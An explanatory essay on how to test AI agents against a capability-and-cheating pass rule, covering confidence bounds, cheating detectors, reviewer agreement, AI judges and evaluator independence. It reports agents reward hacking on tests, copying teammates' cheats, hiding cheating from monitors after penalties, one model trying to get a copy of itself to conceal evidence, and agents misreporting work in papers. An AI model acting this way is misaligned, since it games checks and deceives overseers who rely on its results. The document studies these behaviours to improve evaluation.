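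The estimates are so far apart because much of the evidence about long tasks came from runs with cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the collection's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If the cheating runs count as successes, the fitted success rate falls so slowly that it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest tasks. Removing those runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks without any data, so there is little evidence of where the success rate falls. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

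METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This evidence is weaker than a direct test, because relying on the trend assumes that Sol is not a sudden jump above it. Sol's poor result on Epoch AI's later test of inventing training methods is consistent with METR's conclusion. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

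An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. Removing runs would have been even less practical for Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of tasks. According to MIRI, METR found cheating attempts in about 80% of those runs.

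### Showing that cheating is rare

A cap requires a different calculation from a gain, because the evaluator has to show that something hardly ever happens. Suppose an agent cheats in a proportion *p* of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs contain no cheating is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to the chosen error rate *α*:

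upper bound = 1 − *α*<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

At 95% confidence (*α* = 0.05), 20 clean runs give an upper bound of 13.9% on the behaviour's rate, and 100 give 3.0%. It takes 299 clean runs to get below 1%. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean ones. Ordinary testing therefore can't establish the very low rates people would want for the most harmful behaviour.

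If some runs contain cheating, the upper bound is the rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. With *k* cheating runs in *n*, it is the value of *p* that solves

Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>*k*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = *α*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs from *n*.

Suppose the agent under the hypothetical rule cheats in 4 of 500 runs. It fails condition (b) because the upper bound is about 1.8%, even though the observed rate is only 0.8%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would cheat in 4 or fewer of 500 runs about 44% of the time. The following table shows how many runs it takes to bring the upper bound below 1%.

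| Cheating runs found | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 4 | 913 |

The evaluator has to pick one row before testing, because extending the test to 473 runs after finding one cheat in 299 gives the agent a second chance to pass.

Requiring 299 clean runs also fails many agents that meet the cap. An agent that cheats in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. Even one that cheats in 0.1% of runs would fail about a quarter of the time. To give the first agent an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 1,900 runs and would have to allow up to 12 cheats.

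Grouped tasks weaken this evidence, as they weaken evidence of gains, because 299 runs of ten tasks reveal little about whether the agent cheats on other kinds of task.

### Missed cases and false alarms

So far the calculation has assumed that the evaluator recognises every cheat. Real evaluations have too many long runs for people to read them all, so they rely on automatic detectors. Let *s* be the share of cheating runs that the detector flags and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is then

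*q* = *s p* + *f* (1 − *p*),

which can be rearranged to give the true cheating rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the four cheats in 500 runs were found by a detector that catches 80% of cheating and never raises a false alarm. The estimated cheating rate then rises from 0.8% to 1.0%, and its upper bound from 1.8% to 2.3%. With this detector, an agent needs 373 runs without a flag to meet the cap, instead of 299. If the detector catches only half of all cheating, the agent needs 598.

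False alarms, by contrast, make the measured rate too high. If the same detector also flags 0.5% of honest runs, the estimated true rate from four flags in 500 runs is only about 0.4%. An honest agent would get 2.5 flags on average in 500 runs, and would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a flag.

People can remove the false alarms by reading the four flagged runs. Missed cases are much harder to find because they are among the other 496. If a reviewer reads 50 of those at random and finds no cheating, there could still be up to 27 missed cases, or more than 5% of the runs. For a cap of 1%, an evaluator must either read most of the runs or measure beforehand how much cheating the detector misses.

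Published figures for detectors often concern precision, the share of flagged runs that contain cheating. Precision depends on how common cheating is. The detector that catches 80% of cheats and flags 0.5% of honest runs has a precision of over 99% for a system that cheats in half its runs, but only 62% for one that cheats in 1%. Vaid reports a precision of 78% in a first experiment and at least 99.4% in the next six, after revising the detector. The revision probably helped, but cheating was also much more common in the later experiments, which by itself raises precision. Vaid also used other language models to check a random tenth of the unflagged submissions for missed cases.

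*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three cheating detectors with human review: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Borderline cases may matter more for a strict cap, because a few of them can decide whether a system passes. Asking a system whether it cheated cannot replace a detector. In work by the UK's AI Security Institute, models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them, CyberScoop reported.

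### Published rates and published limits

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for a range of models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

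Neither account gives the number of runs, which matters a great deal for Astra. Its 0.8% could be 1 run in 125, with an upper bound of 3.7%, or 8 in 1,000, with an upper bound of 1.4%. Both would fail a 1% cap on the upper bound. At an observed rate of 0.8%, meeting that cap would take about 7,000 independent runs. The gap between Astra and Grok is far too large for this uncertainty to affect the comparison.

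The number of scenarios also limits what an evaluation can show. A system that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still reliably cheat in up to 11% of similar situations, however many times the evaluator repeated each scenario.

Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

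Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in how easy and how tempting it is to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, the next-lowest rate was 39%, and Grok had 78%. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% on another test and did not cheat at all in Vaid's experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 older models. A cap on cheating is therefore meaningful only if the rule names the test. The rule should also fix the prompt, because instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, as Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew.

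How often an agent behaves unsafely depends on the test conditions. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, which gives an agent a safe method that always fails and a harmful one that works. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful method 2.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Under maximum pressure, it did so 10.5% of the time when the harmful tool's name revealed the danger and 40.3% when the name sounded harmless. The average across models rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. A cap of 5% would therefore pass o3 without pressure and fail it under maximum pressure. Agents at work do run into methods that keep failing, so a rule should apply the cap to the rate under pressure.

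Most developers' safety policies do not rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names two exceptions, xAI and Magic, whose policies rely on them much more. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) applies the company's policy to behaviours linked to malicious use and loss of control.

Outside groups have started to publish minimum standards for safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a standard from the nonprofit FAR.AI and a test for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models, and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these two models, the 1,000 random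 attacks give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that succeed. This is a strong result, but if the true share were 0.3%, someone who tried another 1,000 would have a 95% chance of finding one that works.

A cap on cheating should depend on how many cheating runs it would allow and how serious they could be. A company that runs 100,000 agent tasks a day could have nearly 1,000 cheating runs a day under a 1% cap. That may be acceptable if each one is a skipped check that a colleague would notice, but not if some involve deleting data or hiding what happened. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Of 44 incidents, 25 involved both. A pass rule could likewise set one cap for ordinary shortcuts and a much stricter one for concealment, although testing a limit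 of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

### From single agents to groups

A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may greatly underestimate the rate among agents working together. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

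Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of the single agents whose instructions said this and whose record was empty, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

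An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All of this cheating happened on one programming problem. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network contained a planted cheater.

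Consider what the main result could do to a 1% cap. Each of 100 agents cheats with a probability of 1% when nobody else has, so the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If the system accepts that first cheat, all the others see it and 94% of them copy it, then the average cheating rate across such teams is about 60%. This is close to a worst case. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, and most agents at work do. The first 14 experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. (By the formula for zero events, its true cheating rate in that situation could still be up to 3.5%.)

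Evidence from less controlled settings suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In Paglieri and colleagues' case study of 100 research agents, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and agents used it to fake solutions to the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they could not stop the exploit. OpenAI agents also shared methods on a message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much of their behaviour they learned from others.

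A developer that plans to use agents in teams should test them in teams. Each team counts as one observation, because agents that read each other's work do not provide independent evidence. A team of 299 agents with no cheating is therefore only one clean run, and it would take 299 such teams to show that fewer than 1% of teams contain any cheating. An alternative that needs less testing is to measure separately how often a first cheat arises and how many agents follow when the evaluator plants one.

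### Penalties and concealment

A developer whose model fails a cap will change the model and try again. The obvious change is to penalise detected cheating during training, but this rewards a model for avoiding detection as well as for being honest. Vaid cites two studies in which models learned to hide their cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025) made a monitor's judgement of the model's reasoning part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found concealment even when the penalty applied only to a model's final actions, and the concealment carried over to tasks the model had not seen.

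A cap on detected cheating can favour the model that cheats more. Suppose one version of an agent cheats in 2% of runs and the detector catches 80% of those runs, while another cheats in 4% but hides it so well that the detector catches only 10%. The detected rates are 1.6% and 0.4%, so with enough runs, only the second version will meet a 1% cap.

When METR assessed Sol, it took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and METR thought it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. METR also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they "may have learned to evade detection". In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another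 copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

The evidence for concern is more convincing than the evidence for reassurance. A monitor's success at catching open cheating is only weak evidence that it would catch a model that was trying to hide. Astra had a low rate on Gray Swan's test less than six months after Sol's record on METR's. This could reflect a real improvement, better concealment or a difference between the tests, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

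One partial remedy is to treat detectors like held-out tasks, keeping at least one away from training and from everyone who chooses between versions of the model. If the measured cheating rate falls with the detector used in training but not with the held-out one, the model has probably learned to hide its cheating. This check fails if the model has learned to evade both detectors, or if it recognises the test and behaves well only there. METR concludes that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether a model has become more honest or just harder to catch, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

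## What human reviewers are asked to decide

Condition (c) of the hypothetical rule requires two of three blinded experts to accept an agent's work, but "accept" could mean several things. An expert might check that a result is correct, judge whether it is new or useful, or read the agent's records for cheating. Someone also has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the system has reached the threshold. A rule that requires only "expert review" doesn't specify which of these jobs must be done.

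| Job | What the reviewer needs to see | What counts as acceptance | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking correctness | The result and the code, data or proof behind it | The result holds when someone else reruns or rederives it | Find the disputed step and check it again |
| Judging novelty or usefulness | The finished work and earlier work on the same question | A score at or above a level fixed beforehand | A majority vote or an extra reviewer |
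| Reading for cheating | The task's instructions and the full record of the run | Nothing in the run fits the written definition of cheating | A further reader, then scores under both readings |
| Deciding on the threshold | All the results, their uncertainty and any dissent | The evidence fits the wording of the threshold | A named person or body decides and gives reasons |

Competent experts who disagree about whether a finding is correct will usually come to agree, but they can disagree indefinitely about whether it is interesting. A rule that depends on judgements of interest therefore needs a method for counting votes that is fixed in advance.

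### Correctness in mathematics

These jobs are unusually easy to separate in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, reviewers don't need to decide whether the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but they still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one and whether the work credits earlier results.

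Lean can't check whether a proof credits the human work it builds on, because a proof is just as valid without acknowledgements. Outside experts could therefore accept a system's proof as correct and still object that it leaves out this credit. The objection would matter for a capability claim, because the more of the argument people had already worked out, the less the proof shows about what the system can do by itself.

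The formal statement can also be wrong even if every line of the proof is correct. One example concerns the Millennium Prize problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the problem. The problem is to prove that such a theory exists in four dimensions for every symmetry group of a certain kind, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

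In *New Member*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line Lean proof of both Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap, with no unproved steps. The main theorem states that there is an object with a property named "is_pure_su3_ym". Lean can confirm that the object has this property, but someone who knows the physics has to read the definition and judge whether it captures Yang–Mills theory. The name refers only to the symmetry group SU(3), whereas the prize problem covers a whole family of groups. The proof also builds on Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science, which a reader would have to assess separately.

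A large developer's announcements need the same check. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published material makes a narrower claim than the earlier announcement did, and that OpenAI would not claim the prize.

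### Novelty and usefulness

Proof checkers can't verify most research, and a correct result may still be worthless. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors, who were best placed to judge the agent's paper, then graded it as they would a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

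The agents did practically all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. A test that scored only those steps would have passed them. But the first paper, on the personas of language models, scored 2 when David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed it. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave a 1 to the second paper, on ways to detect that data have changed since a model was trained. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

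The verdict depended on what the reviewers were asked. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave the agents a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, and a 60% chance of producing something that would interest the original authors. Both agents produced minor findings that the reviewers considered relevant, so the same reviewers would probably have passed the same papers on the second, easier criterion.

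Two papers are also a very small sample, so the study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. By the formula used earlier for events that never occur, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The scores are more informative than the count of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

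For Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs, which they could have used in their own work. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which does not give the number of graders. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being one that METR would run. A pass rule that required a useful design would fail Opus 5.5, but one that used METR's bar might just pass it.

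Epoch AI judged models by the standard it sets for its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every model's output if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the employee standard.

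A model that scores 65% on a task's requirements may rarely complete the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. To succeed on half its attempts, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. In practice, some requirements are harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earn their points on the easier ones.

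A reader can catch mistakes that a simple score might miss. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

No model met the standard, partly because of the tasks Epoch chose. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, the test will always consist of tasks that models can't do. A pass rule based on such a test should still count the mastered tasks.

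### Blinding

Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it more harshly, or may be impressed that an AI could write one at all. Hiding the authorship from them (blinding) prevents this. It also helps to hide other information, such as the other reviewers' scores and the verdict the developer hopes for. To check whether the blinding worked, the evaluator can mix agents' work with people's and ask the reviewers to guess which is which. If they nearly always guess correctly, the style of the agents' work has revealed its source.

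The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have preferred their own approach. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and the agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. With papers closer to the borderline, the bias could matter a great deal. Reviewers who are too harsh make an achievement claim harder to pass, which is the less serious mistake, but for a rule-out claim they would make a system look less capable than it is.

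Developers can get blinded reviews by submitting an agent's papers to a conference, but those reviews are unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a committee accepts a weak paper 10% of the time, ten weak papers have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 is easier to assess because its developers disclosed the results of all three papers submitted to a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

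### Agreement beyond chance

The reliability of reviewers' verdicts depends on how often different reviewers agree. But the share of matching verdicts can be misleading, because reviewers who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A rejects | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 80 papers. But if each had accepted 15 papers at random, they would still have agreed on about 74.5, because 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

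κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both reviewers had accepted half of the papers and still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60.

The NeurIPS figures imply a kappa of about 0.33. If a second committee would reject half of the papers the first accepts, and the two committees disagree on a quarter of all papers, each must accept about a quarter of all papers. Chance agreement is then 62.5%, compared with an observed 75%.

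Reports often leave out the information needed for this calculation. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized older tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, pointing out that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a "gold subset" of tasks. With two possible verdicts, 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 if the experts use both equally often, but only 0.09 if they give one of them 80% of the time.

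A pass rule could require a minimum kappa in a trial round before the real review. That round should include both good and bad papers, since reviewers who see only bad ones can't show that they can recognise a good one. If kappa is low, discussing the disputed papers and rewriting the criteria may help more than adding reviewers. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may all make the same mistake.

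### How often a panel of three is wrong

Suppose each of the three experts in condition (c) is right 80% of the time, whether the work deserves acceptance or not. The panel reaches the wrong verdict when at least two of them are wrong. If they err independently, the probability is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The panel therefore errs 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one expert. Requiring all three to accept would reduce false passes to 0.8%, but the panel would then reject 48.8% of the work that deserves to pass.

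Experts with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 10% of the papers mislead every expert, for example because they contain a statistical error that nobody in the field looks for. If each expert is right on 80% of all the papers, then each is wrong on about 11% of the others.

| How the experts err | Panel of three is wrong | Panel of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 2.0% |
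| 10% of papers mislead everyone | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

Adding reviewers to a panel makes it much more accurate if their errors are independent. But if similar experts are misled by the same papers, adding more of them soon stops helping, and it is better to add someone from another field or someone whose job is to rerun the code.

How far an acceptance can be trusted also depends on the share of good papers among the submissions. If only one paper in ten deserves to pass, the independent panel of three will accept about 9 good papers and 9.4 bad ones per 100 submissions. More than half of the accepted papers are then bad, even though the panel judges nearly 90% of submissions correctly. When an agent can cheaply produce hundreds of papers, expert review works better after other checks than on its own.

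### AI systems as judges

Expert review is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models as judges. Three copies of one model are much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, because their judgments may vary randomly but they share the model's systematic errors.

Experts usually check an AI judge by grading some of the same work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this in a study that Inc. Russia reported. Ten specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open scientific problems, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each of the 135 papers four times. None met all of the specialists' requirements, and 114 failed on scientific integrity. Scientists who checked GPT-6 Astra's judgments always agreed with it about the direction of the research, but only about two thirds of the time about scientific quality.

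Two-thirds agreement between the judge and the scientists may be no better than chance. The judge, Astra, failed 84% of the papers on integrity. If its verdicts on quality were about as harsh, and the scientists rejected the same share at random, the two would agree about 74% of the time. Astra also judged its own papers. Of the 21 papers it found free of violations, 11 were its own and 6 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These may well be the best systems, but a judge from a different developer would make the ranking much more convincing.

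The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments came closer to the human verdicts. The agents' self-review never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the experts later found, but it listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the stricter reviewers may reject everything, which can't be tested with only two papers that were both bad. Kappa is undefined when all reviewers reject every paper, because chance agreement is already 100%.

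In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave five papers by an autonomous agent favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated them below main-conference level. Nobody had calibrated these ratings against human decisions, so they don't show that a real workshop would have accepted the papers. METR did compare models with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse.

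A system may also learn to tailor its work to its judge. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests comparing an AI judge's scores with experts' scores on a random sample. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores stay the same, the system is probably fitting its work to the judge. Evaluators therefore need to recheck an AI judge's agreement with experts for every new system.

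### Reading the records for cheating

A reviewer who sees only a finished paper will miss most cheating. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the most common violation was describing steps the system had not carried out. Systems also reported numbers that didn't match their own logs, and in 21 cases they narrowed the task without disclosing it. To find any of these violations, a reviewer has to compare the paper with the record of the run.

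Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the data did not support them. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Both sides accept what the agents did and disagree only about the definition of reward hacking, so more reading would not settle the disagreement.

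Human reviewers can change a result substantially, as they did with METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4. It would be sensible to keep them from knowing which model produced a run or whether disqualifying it would change the verdict, since knowing either could influence a borderline decision.

### Staff surveys

When assessing AI that speeds up AI research, developers can also ask their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's headcount.

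Using this answer to judge a threshold takes several assumptions. Someone who would give up 40% of the headcount presumably thinks that 60 people with agents achieve at least as much as 100 without, so that agents raise output per person about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. If such an assistant contributes as much as another researcher, the threshold is 50% of the headcount, and an answer of 40% falls short. If the assistant contributes two thirds as much, 40% is exactly enough. The same answers can therefore support either verdict unless someone decides before the survey how much of a researcher's output an assistant adds.

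Anthropic's threshold is even harder to judge from a survey, because it concerns the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. Researchers can say how their own work has changed, but they can't observe how fast the company would have advanced without AI.

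Employees also have a stake in the answer, which could bias them either way, because a high number impresses investors but crossing a threshold can bring restrictions on their own work. The opinions of 20 colleagues who have read the same internal reports are also not fully independent. A more trustworthy survey would have outsiders write the question, choose respondents at random and publish the whole range of answers.

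Timing people with and without AI would avoid relying on opinions, but this has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers withholding tasks from such a study because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. This removes the tasks AI helps with most, so the measured benefit is too low. Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task a poorer measure of how much they get done.

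### Who makes the final decision

The reviewers described so far supply evidence, but the developer usually decides whether its model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that no developer should make these decisions about its own model. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI may have been right about the fix, but the institute had no power to delay the release until it could check.

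Outside reviewers also depend on developers for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see, but they have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

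Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work. She read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her reading has no formal effect because Anthropic applies its own policy. Mother Jones notes that bank examiners work under much stricter independence rules, while METR's access remains at Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which should let them see more but doesn't give them a formal say in Anthropic's decisions.

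## Combining the checks into stages

An agent passes the hypothetical rule only if it shows a useful gain, rarely cheats and has the approval of two experts. The rule leaves open the order of the checks, what happens when one is inconclusive, and how often the three together produce the wrong verdict.

Evaluators often arrange their checks as gates, so that a claim has to pass one before the next one counts. This can save time. A held-out test may take an afternoon, while three experts may need days, so evaluators call in the experts only for agents that have passed the test. The order also matters because some questions depend on the answers to others. For example, evaluators need to show that there is an improvement before they ask where it came from.

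The two reasons can conflict. A gain obtained by cheating doesn't count, so the check for cheating logically comes first, but reading hundreds of runs takes more work than computing a score. An evaluator who computes the score first should treat it as provisional until the readers have finished checking the runs for cheating.

### The gates of the Discovery Certification Protocol

The Discovery Certification Protocol (Ning et al., September 2026) is a detailed example of such a sequence. It evaluates a single result found by an AI agent, such as a faster program. A result that passes the first two gates earns the grade Core, and one that also passes the third earns the grade Evidence.

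The first step is registration, in which the claimant fixes the task, model, tools, budget, baseline and statistical analysis before the run. The claimant also divides an error budget among the checks. In the main audits this was 5% in total, with 1% for each of three tests and 0.5% for each of four smaller ones. An audit uses up its share once it has started, even if nobody finishes it. After registration, the agent does its research and commits to a final output before anyone sees that output's score on the sealed test.

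Registration also separates the agent's starting information, such as examples it was given, from what it learned during the run, such as measurements from experiments it chose.

**Gate 1** requires the lower confidence bound on the gain over the baseline to be at least the smallest useful gain. When the sealed test covers every case the claim is about, the evaluator can use the exact gain instead.

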